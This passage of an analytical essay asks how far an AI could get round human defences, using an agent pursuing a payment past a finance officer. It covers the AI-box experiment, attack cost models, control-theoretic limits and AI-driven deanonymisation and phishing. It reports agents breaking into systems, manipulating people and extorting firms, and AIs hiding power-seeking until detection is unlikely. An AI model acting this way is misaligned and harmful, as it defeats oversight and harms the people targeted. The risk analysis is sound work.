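In the quiz, the first of these requirements is already met, because the superintelligence starts inside the machine. An AI trying to get round the finance officer would start outside. If her company releases payments from an isolated computer, getting software on to that computer is the hard part. An attacker who had managed it could probably tamper with the payment right there, without sending anything out.

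The access requirements of both attacks support the sceptic's claim that an attacker must have some working channel. Each attack starts from access that the attacker already has, such as a camera with a good view or software inside the machine, and turns it into access that the defenders thought they had withheld. But a sceptic can't safely conclude that a company is secure because it has closed every channel on a list, since hardly anyone would have listed the light on a pair of speakers.

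### Whether a mind can be secure

The last question is what a superintelligence could do to a person's mind by talking to her. Much of this is persuasion, but Yudkowsky's claim is broader. An engineer can state a security condition for software, such as never writing to a given part of memory, and try to prove that the software meets it. Oldhand suggests some equivalents for people. They might never accept an invalid argument, never enter a state that endangers themselves or others, or pick up bad ideas only by individual accident, never from one another. No human mind meets any of these conditions. Oldhand pictures an attacker who studies the brain as a collection of parts, including those that produce a stubborn refusal, and looks for a path through them.

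A refusal can be useful to an attacker because it is predictable. If the finance officer turns down every unusual request and refers it to her director, an attacker can get a request to the director with the officer's name on it by sending it to her.

Oldhand's premise does not fully support his conclusion, however, because something can lack a guarantee of security without having a weakness that an attacker can find and reach. Most software has no proof of security either, and breaking into it still takes a particular fault and a way to get at it. He is also talking about the mind, while most of the officer's defences lie outside it. Nobody can promise that she will never misread a screen, but her bank can refuse to send any large payment until a second person at another site confirms it. The memory-chip objection applies to that condition, since it covers only what its designers thought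 of. But a bank can still state and test the condition, and nobody knows how to state and test one for a brain.

### Losing at chess without foreseeing the moves

Sceptics often ask people who hold this view to describe the route the AI would take. A common answer is that they don't have to, because a chess player can expect to lose to a stronger opponent without foreseeing the moves. Liron Shapira, in *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!* (2026), an episode of his debate programme about AI risk, says that he doesn't know what move such an opponent will make but can model it as an agent that will win. Similarly, a householder can expect a professional burglar to get in without knowing which window he will use.

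Shapira's guest, an AI enthusiast who goes by Lumpenspace, asked whether a mouse should likewise expect a human to win at taking cheese. The joke makes a good point about aims, since a mouse has no idea what people want, but it doesn't help the finance officer, because everyone in her case knows the AI is trying to get the payment.

A more serious difficulty is that predictions about chess rest on a record of past games. Under the usual Elo formula, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is the gap in rating points and a draw counts as half a win. A gap of 400 points gives 91 per cent, and 800 gives 99 per cent. People trust these figures because they have seen very many games under the same rules. No such ratings exist for attacks on finance officers, let alone for a superintelligence.

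Both players can see the whole chess board, which lets a program look many moves ahead and favours the cleverer side. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, a set of notes on LessWrong, Davidmanheim observes that there is no feasible way to search social situations and evaluate the outcomes exactly, although he thinks a mind far beyond the human range might manage without such a search. Without exact evaluation, an attacker with 300 possible routes may well have thought of the one that works and still be unable to tell which it is.

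Equal access also matters in chess, where both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster can give up some of his and still beat a beginner, but under the rules no player can win with only a king. An AI with no access is in that position. One with an internet connection has several more pieces, as Gray argued against Cegłowski. An attacker also risks being shut out after a weak attempt, which may prompt the target to call the bank, while a chess player can make a weak move and keep playing.

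With these corrections, the chess argument supports a narrower claim, that an AI may well win by a move the defenders did not expect if it already has good information and a fair amount of access, and can make a few mistakes without failing. Whether it has these advantages at a particular company depends on the facts about that company.

### Published successes and hidden ones

Yudkowsky's security precedents are all attacks that succeeded, so they may be a biased sample. Researchers publish attacks that work, and few write papers about ones that fail. If 200 teams tried outlandish attacks and ten succeeded, readers would hear about the ten and might conclude that outlandish attacks usually work.

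His main point still holds, since one success is enough to refute the word "impossible", however many attempts failed. But the objection does undermine any estimate of how often a searcher will get past a particular target, which is the figure the finance officer would like to have. Selection also works in the opposite direction. Criminals and spies keep quiet about routes they mean to use again, so some defences that appear to have held have in fact been breached. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

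### A game with no transcripts

Near the end of the quiz, Soberskeptic insists that a person can always refuse to connect an AI to the internet, and the host refers him to the AI-box experiment. In this game, one player plays an AI confined to a computer and talks by text to a second player, the gatekeeper, who can release it. Yudkowsky played the AI in two early games in 2002, agreeing to pay $10 in the first and $20 in the second if he failed, and both gatekeepers let him out. He says in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he played three more after people began to offer stakes of thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two. Others have played since, including Tuxedage, who reports one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*.

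Yudkowsky's rules forbid the players to reveal what they said unless both agree, and he has published no transcripts. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether his gatekeepers gave in to something that would work on a real guard. They may have given in out of curiosity, or because they thought losing would draw useful attention to the risks of AI.

Defenders of the game reply that it was only meant to answer people who said nobody could talk them into opening the box, and that the result is enough for this purpose. They are right about that. Some add that if a human can win in two hours, a superintelligence should find it easy. This argument is weaker, because the gatekeepers were volunteers in a game and no real AI would get out if they gave in. Yudkowsky won only one of the three games with large stakes, though three games are too few to show much.

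The rules limit the game's relevance more than the secrecy does. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, an account by a player who lost, explains that the gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. A release obtained by a trick doesn't count, so the finance officer would have won under these rules. Bribes and real threats are also banned. The game therefore tests persuasion and excludes nearly every way for the AI to get out without changing the gatekeeper's mind.

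### What would count against the view

A claim about routes that nobody has thought of is hard to refute. If an AI fails to reach the payment, a believer can say that a cleverer one would have succeeded, and if every listed route is closed, that an unlisted one is open. Jakub Kraus reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Lawfare in December 2025. He wrote that one of the questions they do not settle, and perhaps cannot, is whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Yudkowsky's general forecasting record doesn't settle it either. People dispute that record, for instance in the LessWrong discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, but much of the argument there is about how fast AI would progress.

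Events in 2026 support the view better than the quiz does, because AI agents did the searching. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that by March Anthropic had found nation-state-level hacking ability in its model Mythos. They also mention the attack on Hugging Face in July and a similar incident with Anthropic's AI in which the agents manipulated people. Professionals were guarding these systems, but all of the systems were connected to the internet, where a wide search has the most options to try. The incidents are therefore much weaker evidence about a payment that leaves from one isolated machine.

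A testable version of the view would name a target, the AI's starting access, a budget and a time limit. Before the test, the defenders would list every route they could think of, whether or not they had closed it. A series of increasingly capable AIs would then attack, each with the same starting access. If the view is right, the more capable AIs should succeed more often, and some of the successes should come by routes missing from the list. It would count against the view if stronger AIs did no better than weaker ones, or if they succeeded only by routes that the defenders had listed but not closed.

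Failed attacks by a single AI would be weaker evidence against this case than failures by several generations of AI. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance per attempt would fail 300 independent attempts in a row only about 5 per cent of the time, so 300 failures would be fairly good evidence that this attacker's chance against this target is below 1 per cent, but a more capable AI's chance could be higher. People who believe that a wide enough search finds a way would find it much harder to explain a success rate that stayed near zero through several generations, and a sceptic who trusts the isolated machine and its three approvers should be willing to predict that result.

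## The intermediate case that the bounds are costs which can fall

Some people take a position between the sceptics and their opponents. They accept that friction is real, but they think an attacker can overcome most of it with enough labour, money, time and risk. On their view, the finance officer's defences raise the amount of each needed to reach the payment, but that amount can fall, so defences that keep attackers away this year may not do so next year. It falls when the AI is more capable, runs as more copies, has more money, or is willingly given authority by people. An isolated machine or a second approver still helps, but mainly by raising the amount again.

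### Seeking power and getting it

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later. But he warns that getting from "seeks power" to "gets/keeps power" is not trivial, especially on a large scale. He lists things such an AI might need, including secrecy, computing power, money, automated equipment and human labour, and asks how easily it could obtain them. The answers are matters of degree and also depend on the opposition, since an AI that is a superb hacker by today's standards may still fail against the defences of its own time.

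Carlsmith also objects to measuring the AI against single people. A system that far outperforms the best individual workers may not outperform the best groups, which have the best technology and perhaps AI of their own. The finance officer, for example, has the help of her bank's fraud team and monitoring software. But a group protects her only while it is watching, and in the Bangladesh theft two central banks could not reach each other over a weekend. Carlsmith also grants that human organisations remain limited by human abilities, and that AIs can form groups too.

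In a footnote he adds that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to make attempts that will probably fail. They may behave well for a long time because an open bid for power is not yet worth the risk of detection. If so, the officer can't conclude much from a year without attacks. Perhaps no agent wanted the payment, or perhaps several did but judged an attempt too difficult or risky. In the second case, attacks could begin soon after they became easier or safer to carry out, with no earlier failures to warn her. This assumes that AIs judge their chances well, which they do not always do. Hugging Face caught the OpenAI agent that broke into its systems, so that agent either misjudged the risk or gave it little weight.

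### Limits that loosen over years

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrows a notion from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence achieves little when something else is in short supply. He guesses at five things that could be:

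- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and people answer messages at their own pace;
- data, which thought can't replace if nobody has collected it;
- intrinsic complexity, because some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can;
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
- physical laws.

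Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence heavily at first. He thinks intelligence "increasingly routes around" them over time, although only physical laws are absolute and the rest never quite disappear. For instance, an AI might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals, or help build the instrument that collects the missing data.

He is writing about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, but an agent may need a payment released by Friday. If the only director who can overrule the officer is away until Monday, his holiday is a hard limit on this payment. An agent that has a year and can target any company can wait until it finds one where the director is available. The same obstacle can therefore stop a single attempt but barely slow a long campaign.

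The fourth factor needs adjusting before it applies to her. Amodei observes that an aligned AI, one whose aims fit with people's, would not want to break laws or harm anyone. An agent working round the officer's refusal may have no such scruple, in which case the law matters to it only as far as somebody is likely to enforce it.

Most of Amodei's evidence comes from biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He infers that biology is short of insight. Similarly, in security, speakers had power lights long before anyone thought of filming one to recover a secret key. But in both cases everything else the discoverers needed was already available, so the examples show what intelligence can do when nothing else is missing, and are weaker evidence that it can make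 up for a missing login. Amodei doesn't treat the five factors as a reason to relax. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on AI's risks, he says that the level of AI he described in 2024 raises civilisational concerns.

### Numbers in place of genius

Getting round a person's defences can also become easier without any AI becoming cleverer than a person. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes an AI that can do roughly what a human can do when working remotely from a computer. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training it takes 10^30 computing operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.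 The copies could earn money and rent more computers, and they could pay or threaten people to act for them. For readers who struggle to fear software without a body, Karnofsky suggests imagining a vast number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

Karnofsky's total depends on training costing far more than running, and the figures are only illustrative. With a thousandth of the training budget and the same running cost, the calculation gives about 300,000 copies. That would still be plenty for robbing companies, a far smaller task than the one he has in mind.

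Copies of an AI can read documents, look for flaws in software and watch thousands of companies at once for careless mistakes, but they can't make a finance director read his email sooner. If a route takes two days of research and three days of waiting for other people, adding copies can't cut it below three days.

Besides the ability to run many copies, Noah Smith lists two advantages that machines would have even if they never became much cleverer than people. The first is that they could gather knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors that hardly any rival can match, and Smith argues that spies can't steal the method because it consists of many small tricks spread among the staff. An AI with sensors all over a factory could piece those tricks together. The second advantage is more speculative. There may be regularities, which Smith calls "cloud laws",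 that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain, and an AI might use them as it already uses the patterns of human language.

Smith is writing about productivity, but his point about unwritten knowledge also applies to the finance officer. Much of what protects a company is unwritten, such as whose word counts and which odd request would make the accounts team phone someone. An outsider who had to learn all this by hand might give up, but an AI that could read several years of the company's email might learn it quickly. But the AI would first have to get into the mailboxes, whereas Smith's factory owner installs the sensors himself.

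Companies can themselves make a person's defences easier to get round by delegating authority to an AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an AI's effective power as depending on its capabilities, autonomy, resources, delegated authority, coordination with others and surroundings, though they don't claim that anyone can calculate it. They point out that connecting an unchanged model to an outside service may let it carry out an operation that it could previously only describe. Suppose the officer's company lets its own AI agent pay invoices below $1,000 without asking her. For those invoices, an attacker no longer has to get past her and needs only to mislead the agent. Operators may also widen an agent's role later, so its initial limits are poor evidence of its limits a year on.

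### When an attempt is worth making

An attacker who is in it for profit should make an attempt when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the outcome to him, and C is the full cost, including the expected cost of getting caught. With a 2 per cent chance of success and a cost of $500, the outcome must be worth more than $25,000 (500 / 0.02). If the cost falls to $5, anything worth more than $250 will do. The attacker is no better at breaking in than before, but far more people are now worth attacking.

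The next table applies this to three invented targets. Each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, so an attempt on a $2,000 account is worth $40 on average and an attempt on a $2 million payment is worth $40,000. The guarded company releases payments only from an isolated machine, and an attacker would have to pay an insider $50,000 to help.

| Target | Expected gain | Cost before | Cost after | What changes |
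|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver with $2,000 | $40 | $500 | $5 | Becomes worth attacking |
| Company with a $2 million payment and ordinary defences | $40,000 | $500 | $5 | Was worth attacking already |
| Guarded company with a $2 million payment | $40,000 | $50,500 | $50,005 | Still not worth attacking |

Cheap labour makes the most difference to the saver, because the cost of an attacker's time was nearly all that protected her. Attackers already had reason to go after the ordinary company, and labour was only a small part of the cost of robbing the guarded one. However, some well-defended companies would become less safe if they rely only on attacks being unlikely to succeed. For example, if an attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $2 million, the expected winnings are $200, so an attempt that isn't worth making at $500 becomes profitable on average if cheap labour reduces its cost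 to $5.

Research on internet crime that predates AI agents supports this account of why ordinary people were fairly safe. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Cormac Herley (2016) argues that defending against every possible attack makes sense for high-security systems but is the wrong model for crime against two billion internet users. Criminals have limited gains and real costs, so many attacks that would work are not worth carrying out. His paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that cost about the same however many people they reach from attacks that take effort for each victim. Attackers who use the second kind reach far fewer people, so they have to find victims who are visibly worth more than average.

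*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally open its owner's bank account. Learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Suppose each name costs $2 to find and one in a thousand opens an account holding $1,000. The attacker spends $2 to gain an average of $1. If the cost per name falls to $1, he breaks even, and at one cent he makes an average profit of 99 cents per name, even though people guard their accounts as before. Researchers have begun to measure how far AI cuts the cost of such targeting.

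Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents are removing a limit on attackers. For over a decade, they say, a shortage of skilled labour meant that attackers could tailor attacks only to valuable targets and had to use generic ones on everyone else. Finding and learning to exploit a flaw costs about the same whether a program has ten users or ten million, so attackers concentrated on popular software. Agents make obscure programs worth attacking, and can be profitable even if most of their attempts fail. Zhuo and colleagues have reason to stress the danger, because they want AI attackers to be developed for defence, but their economic argument does not depend on that proposal. If they are right, crime should spread towards smaller and less valuable targets as AI gets cheaper, which fraud statistics could confirm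 or refute.

### Costs that do not fall

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still deny that the cost will fall to $5. Suppose the original $500 was $450 for labour and $50 for the risk of getting caught, from a 1 per cent chance of losing $5,000. If AI cuts the labour to $5 and leaves the risk unchanged, the total is $55 and the outcome has to be worth more than $2,750, so the saver with $2,000 is safe again. As labour gets cheaper, her safety depends more on how often banks and the police catch thieves.

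Greater speed may not reduce that risk. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that attackers often work slowly on purpose because fast activity looks suspicious. Lohn also describes limits that would hold for an extremely advanced intelligence, which could not copy data out of a network faster than the connection allows or guess a truly random password faster than its computers can try the possibilities.

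The password shows how close a cost can come to being a hard limit. There are about 5 × 10^23 possible passwords of 12 random characters drawn from the 95 on a standard keyboard. At a trillion guesses a second, finding one would take about 8,600 years on average. A million times as much computing power would cut that to three days, so this is still a cost. But adding eight more characters would raise it to tens of trillions of years, even with the extra computers. The defender can lengthen the password much more easily than the attacker can add enough computing power to keep up. The attacker's best response is to look for another route, such as a colleague who can reset the password.

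Lohn's limits also include software that its makers have formally proved secure. The proof still depends on assumptions, as in Yudkowsky's memory-chip example, but protecting those assumptions is less work than protecting the software itself.

Defenders can use cheap AI too. Small organisations that could never afford a leading security expert might get the equivalent from an AI. Lohn finds 44 ways in which AI may affect conflict between attackers and defenders, and concludes that no single answer covers them all. He describes individuals as having fairly thin defences, such as antivirus software and two-factor authentication. The saver will therefore probably benefit from defensive AI mainly through what her bank and phone maker do for her. If they are slow to act, attacks will cost less before they become less likely to succeed.

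### An AI that wants the outcome at any price

The opposite objection is that cost hardly matters to an AI that wants something badly enough. Criminals want money, so they stop when robbery is no longer profitable. An AI might pursue a goal that requires this one payment, and it might not mind fines or prison. If it values the payment at the equivalent of $1 billion, an attempt that costs $1 million is worth making if the chance of success is above 1 in 1,000.

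However, a high value doesn't help an AI pay. An agent with $1,000 can't spend $1 million, and if every route has a hard limit, then p is zero and no value is high enough. The objection is stronger when the AI has plenty of resources or when its operator pays without checking the bills closely.

Carlsmith's later work gives a fuller account of such a decision. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) compares an AI's best plan for taking power with its best harmless alternative. Besides the chance of success, it considers how much the AI wants what it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, and how much it would mind failing. As a formula, the AI should go ahead when

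p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

where S is the value of success after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes about the means, F is the value of failure and B is the value of the best harmless alternative. If S is 100, F is −50 and B is 10, an attempt needs a better than 40 per cent chance of success. If S rises to a million and the other values stay the same, about 1 in 17,000 is enough.

But the other values may not stay the same. An AI that cares enormously about an outcome also places a high value on any lawful chance of getting it. If asking openly has a 5 per cent chance of producing the same payment, B rises to 50,000 along with S, and going round the officer needs a slightly better than 5 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile. Failure can also become worse for the AI if it rules out later attempts, which gives a patient AI a reason to wait for better odds, although the Friday deadline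 removes that reason in the finance officer's case.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover avoids these complications by assuming an AI so powerful that it could easily succeed in many ways. Such an AI hardly needs to consider failure and can pick a method it doesn't object to. He considers that assumption very demanding and finds it much less clear what a weaker AI would do. In a comment on the post, Matthew Barnett goes further and argues that even an easy takeover could be a bad choice for the AI if it could get nearly as much through work and trade. Other commenters doubt that an AI with very different values would find work and trade very appealing.

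In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith applies the framework to an employee deciding whether to hack her company's payment system. Companies deal with such temptations partly by making theft difficult and partly by hiring people who think it is wrong, and he wants AI developers to do both. The finance officer's company can also improve the alternative to theft by letting the agent put its case openly to the finance director. The agent then has less reason to go behind the officer's back, provided it thinks the director is more likely to agree than the theft is to succeed.

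## How much an AI can know about its target

Whether an agent does better by asking or stealing depends on its chance of success, which depends partly on what it knows about the officer. A plan that would work while she is on leave may fail if she is at her desk. Sceptics say intelligence alone can't supply facts like this, while their opponents expect a good enough mind to infer many of them. Mathematical results settle part of the disagreement by showing that there is a limit to how far anyone can control a system without knowing its state.

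### What a bit of knowledge is worth

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If a system is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

When all the states are equally likely, this is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the right one, provided that each answer halves the possibilities. Eight equally likely states have an entropy of three bits, and a state that is certain has an entropy of zero. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing, C, reduces uncertainty about another, X:

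I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

Here H(X|C) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows C.

Suppose the finance director is away and has put one of eight managers in charge of urgent payments. To the attacker, all eight are equally likely, and each would require a different approach. If he has only one try and no other information, his chance of choosing the right approach is 1 in 8, however clever he is. If he learns that the manager works upstairs, where four of the eight have their desks, he has gained one bit of information and his chance rises to 1 in 4. A second bit raises it to 1 in 2, and a third makes him certain.

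Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a general limit of this kind in 2000. They study how far a controller can reduce a system's entropy, because holding a system in a chosen state means removing the uncertainty about where it will end up. (They note that control takes more than this.) Their result is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves if it observes the system before acting, ΔH_open is the most that a controller can achieve by acting blind, and I(X;C) is what the observing controller knows about the system. Each bit of knowledge therefore adds at most one bit of control to the best blind action.

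A later and fuller paper by Touchette and Lloyd, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short proof. Once a controller has made an observation, it is in the same position as a blind controller facing a narrower range of possibilities. The observation reduces the uncertainty by I(X;C) on average, and the action that follows can remove no more of the remaining uncertainty than the best blind action could. Somebody who doesn't know what the controller saw is at least as uncertain about the outcome as somebody who does, so the total reduction can't exceed the sum of these two amounts.

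The simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller achieves nothing, because the switch is equally likely to end up in either position whatever the controller does. A controller that can see the switch can always leave it at 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the controller gets only about 0.53 bits of information, and it leaves the switch at 1 one time in ten.

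### Routes that need no knowledge of the target

An attacker who knows little about the officer may still be able to do a lot to her, because the bound also includes the best blind action, which can be very effective. If the controller in the example had a reset button that set the switch to 0 from either position, it could use the button without checking the switch's position. Touchette and Lloyd point out that an action which sends every state to the same result requires no information.

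Some routes resemble the reset button. An agent that wanted to stop a payment rather than make one could succeed by disabling the payment system, whoever was on duty. Changing the company's rules so that the officer no longer decides on a payment works whatever she thinks of the change and whether or not she is at work. Such routes require more access or authority rather than more knowledge.

An action can also work in most states but not all. If one approach would succeed with six of the eight managers, an attacker who knows nothing about them has a 75 per cent chance of success. An attacker who has learned two bits, but whose approaches each work on only one manager, has a 50 per cent chance.

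Criminals don't need to know much about their victims when any victim will do. If a trick works on one person in 500 and costs almost nothing to try, a criminal can try it on everyone without knowing in advance who is vulnerable. Card fraud works somewhat like this, because thieves need a card's details but very little information about its owner. This approach doesn't help an agent that needs one particular officer's approval, since the trick would probably fail on her.

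The bound has a second, less obvious gap. In their fuller paper, Touchette and Lloyd define the best blind action as the best over every possible starting situation, including ones much more favourable than the attacker's own. Suppose a four-digit PIN, which carries about 13.3 bits of information, lets its user rewrite a file of a million bits. An attacker who doesn't know the PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. If he learns those 13.3 bits, he gains control of a million. This doesn't break the bound, because the possible starting situations include one in which the PIN is certain to be the number a blind attacker types.

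Small facts can therefore bring large gains, which is why locks work. The bound supports the sceptics' case most strongly where every case needs a different action and no single fact reveals the right action in the others. A company can move closer to this situation by using a new code for every payment, so that an attacker who learns yesterday's code can't use it today.

### Chaos limits prediction more than control

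*Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a 2023 paper by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson for the research group AI Impacts, describes a limit on prediction that holds even for a mind with unlimited computing power. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Every measurement has some error, so a forecast of such a system eventually becomes useless, even if the forecaster has perfect knowledge of the laws that govern it. They give the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days are less accurate than the historical average for the place.

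Better measurement extends a forecast only a little. If errors double every day, a measurement a thousand times finer adds about ten days of prediction, because log₂(1,000) is roughly 10. A measurement a million times finer adds about 20. Perfect precision would extend the forecast indefinitely, but quantum physics appears to rule it out.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos might make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and precise, long-term control over a person is harder if nobody can predict how she will respond to what she sees and hears. They say nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or how much any chaos in it affects behaviour. They also point out that the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable even when its exact course isn't.

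That last point matters a great deal for the finance officer. Perhaps nobody could predict what she will say to a colleague at lunch next week, but payroll goes out on the same day every month and she approves it. An attacker is mostly interested in routine actions like this, which her colleagues also need to be able to predict for the office to function.

He may not need long forecasts either. A driver can't predict the gusts of wind that will hit his car in the next hour, but he stays in his lane by correcting the steering as they come. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic system of this kind, in which each value comes from the one before by the formula

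x_{n+1} = r x_n (1 − x_n)

With r set to 3.7825, the values of x jump unpredictably. From the 50th step, a controller measured each value and changed r very slightly whenever x came close to a target of about 0.7355. The values then stayed near the target until the 150th step. The researchers then switched the controller off, and the jumping resumed at once.

The bound also gives the minimum information such steering requires. If errors double at each step, the controller must learn at least one bit per step. When errors double daily, an attacker who wanted to forecast 30 days ahead would have to measure the starting point about a billion times (2^30) more finely, but steering for 30 days might take as little as one bit a day. Each bit must be new, because when a controller acts repeatedly, only information it didn't already have reduces the entropy further (Cao and Feito, 2012, *Open Problems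 on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*).

This is a good reply to the argument from chaos, but it works only if the attacker's channel to the officer stays open. If she goes away for a fortnight and the attacker can't observe her, an error that doubles daily grows about 16,000 times before he can correct it. Each correction also gives somebody another chance to notice him. The officer may also realise that someone is steering her and change what she does, which has no equivalent in the simulation.

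A company can also make itself unpredictable on purpose. Suppose it phones the supplier about one payment in five, chosen at random. An attacker can't predict which payments it will choose, however much he knows about the officer. If the call always exposes him, his chance of succeeding with a single payment can't exceed 80 per cent.

### Facts that are already on record

Much of what an attacker wants to know is already recorded in company filings, staff pages, conference programmes and old forum posts. AI has made these facts much easier to gather and connect. That holds even if the investor Clifford Sosin, quoted by Noahpinion, is right to argue, much as Kelly does, that a smarter reasoner "doesn't produce new facts".

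*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of spear phishing, which is fraudulent email written for a particular person. The trial divided 101 participants into four groups. Among those who received ordinary phishing emails, 12 per cent clicked on the link, compared with 54 per cent for emails written by human experts and 54 per cent for emails that an AI wrote after researching the recipients by itself. The AI's research was accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. With about 25 people in each group, the click rates are rough, and some of the difference may come from better writing instead of better knowledge. The rates also don't show how many people would have gone on to make a payment. The trial shows that an AI could already do the research without human help in 2024.

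*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. The agent broke into networks, stole sensitive data and wrote a customised ransom note for each victim, with demands of up to $500,000. It seems to have gained access to each organisation before learning about it. It didn't have to infer what would hurt each organisation most, because it had the organisation's own files.

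Another way to learn about someone is to find what she has written under other names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent identified 226 users (67 per cent), named the wrong person 25 times, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4, and the same work could take a human investigator hours.

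An attacker who already knows the finance officer's name would search in the other direction, from the name to an anonymous account, and Lermen and colleagues tested that too. Their system started from 987 profiles on the professional networking site LinkedIn and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It found about 55 per cent of them when set so that nine in ten of its answers were right, while an older statistical method found 0.1 per cent under the same condition. Both experiments probably make the task look easier than it usually is, since their subjects had linked their accounts publicly and so weren't trying very hard to stay anonymous. In a more realistic test on interview transcripts that Anthropic had redacted and published, the agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists.

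The researchers attribute these results to lower cost rather than superhuman skill, because a good investigator would recognise the same clues. An attacker's cost of a few dollars per person is well within the cost model's limit for an ordinary company's payments.

Newer models can sometimes identify a text's author without a search. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who had written it. One set consisted of 15,136 unpublished, anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of them. It also gave the right username for 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, and for 69 per cent of those by users who had posted more than 500 times in the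 past year.

The journalist Kelsey Piper had run an informal version of this test and described it in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft and from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. But when she gave it passages by friends who publish little under their own names, it couldn't identify them.

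### How far thinking makes up for a thin record

The dispute about intelligence depends on cases where a model has little information, and the results partly support both sides. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 how well it knew various writers before testing it on their work. It identified 92 per cent of stories by authors it said it knew well, 20 per cent of those by authors it knew moderately, and none of the 91 by authors it didn't know. Lermen and colleagues found a similar pattern in film discussions. Their system matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both places it compared, but 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

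More thinking helps when the record is thin but not empty. When Desai and colleagues raised Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its accuracy rose from 8 to 38 per cent for Reddit users it knew only a little, but hardly changed for those it knew very well (88 to 89 per cent). Better models help as well. Fable 5.2 recognised almost twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months before. Today's models may therefore not have extracted everything the record contains, although sceptics are right that intelligence can't identify someone from nothing.

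Staying off the internet protects the officer less than it seems to, because other people post about her. When Claude failed to name one of Piper's friends from messages in a group chat, it guessed two other members of the chat, both close friends of the author. Similarly, an attacker who can't find anything by the officer may learn who works with her from a colleague's photograph of the office party.

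### Private and recent facts

Some facts about a target are recorded only in places the attacker can't see, such as the company's own files and mailboxes, so learning them depends on getting access.

Other facts are not recorded anywhere. The officer may privately distrust one supplier, or have agreed in person with a colleague to phone each other about anything odd. An AI might guess such things from what people in her job usually do, but a guess that is good on average may still be wrong about her.

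Recent facts cause a different problem, because what a model learned in training goes out of date. Desai and colleagues also asked models to work out which AI had written a text. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64 per cent of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It had presumably seen plenty of writing from the older models and very little from the newer ones. Searching the web can help an agent with published facts, but it won't reveal unpublished ones, such as the officer having swapped shifts this morning.

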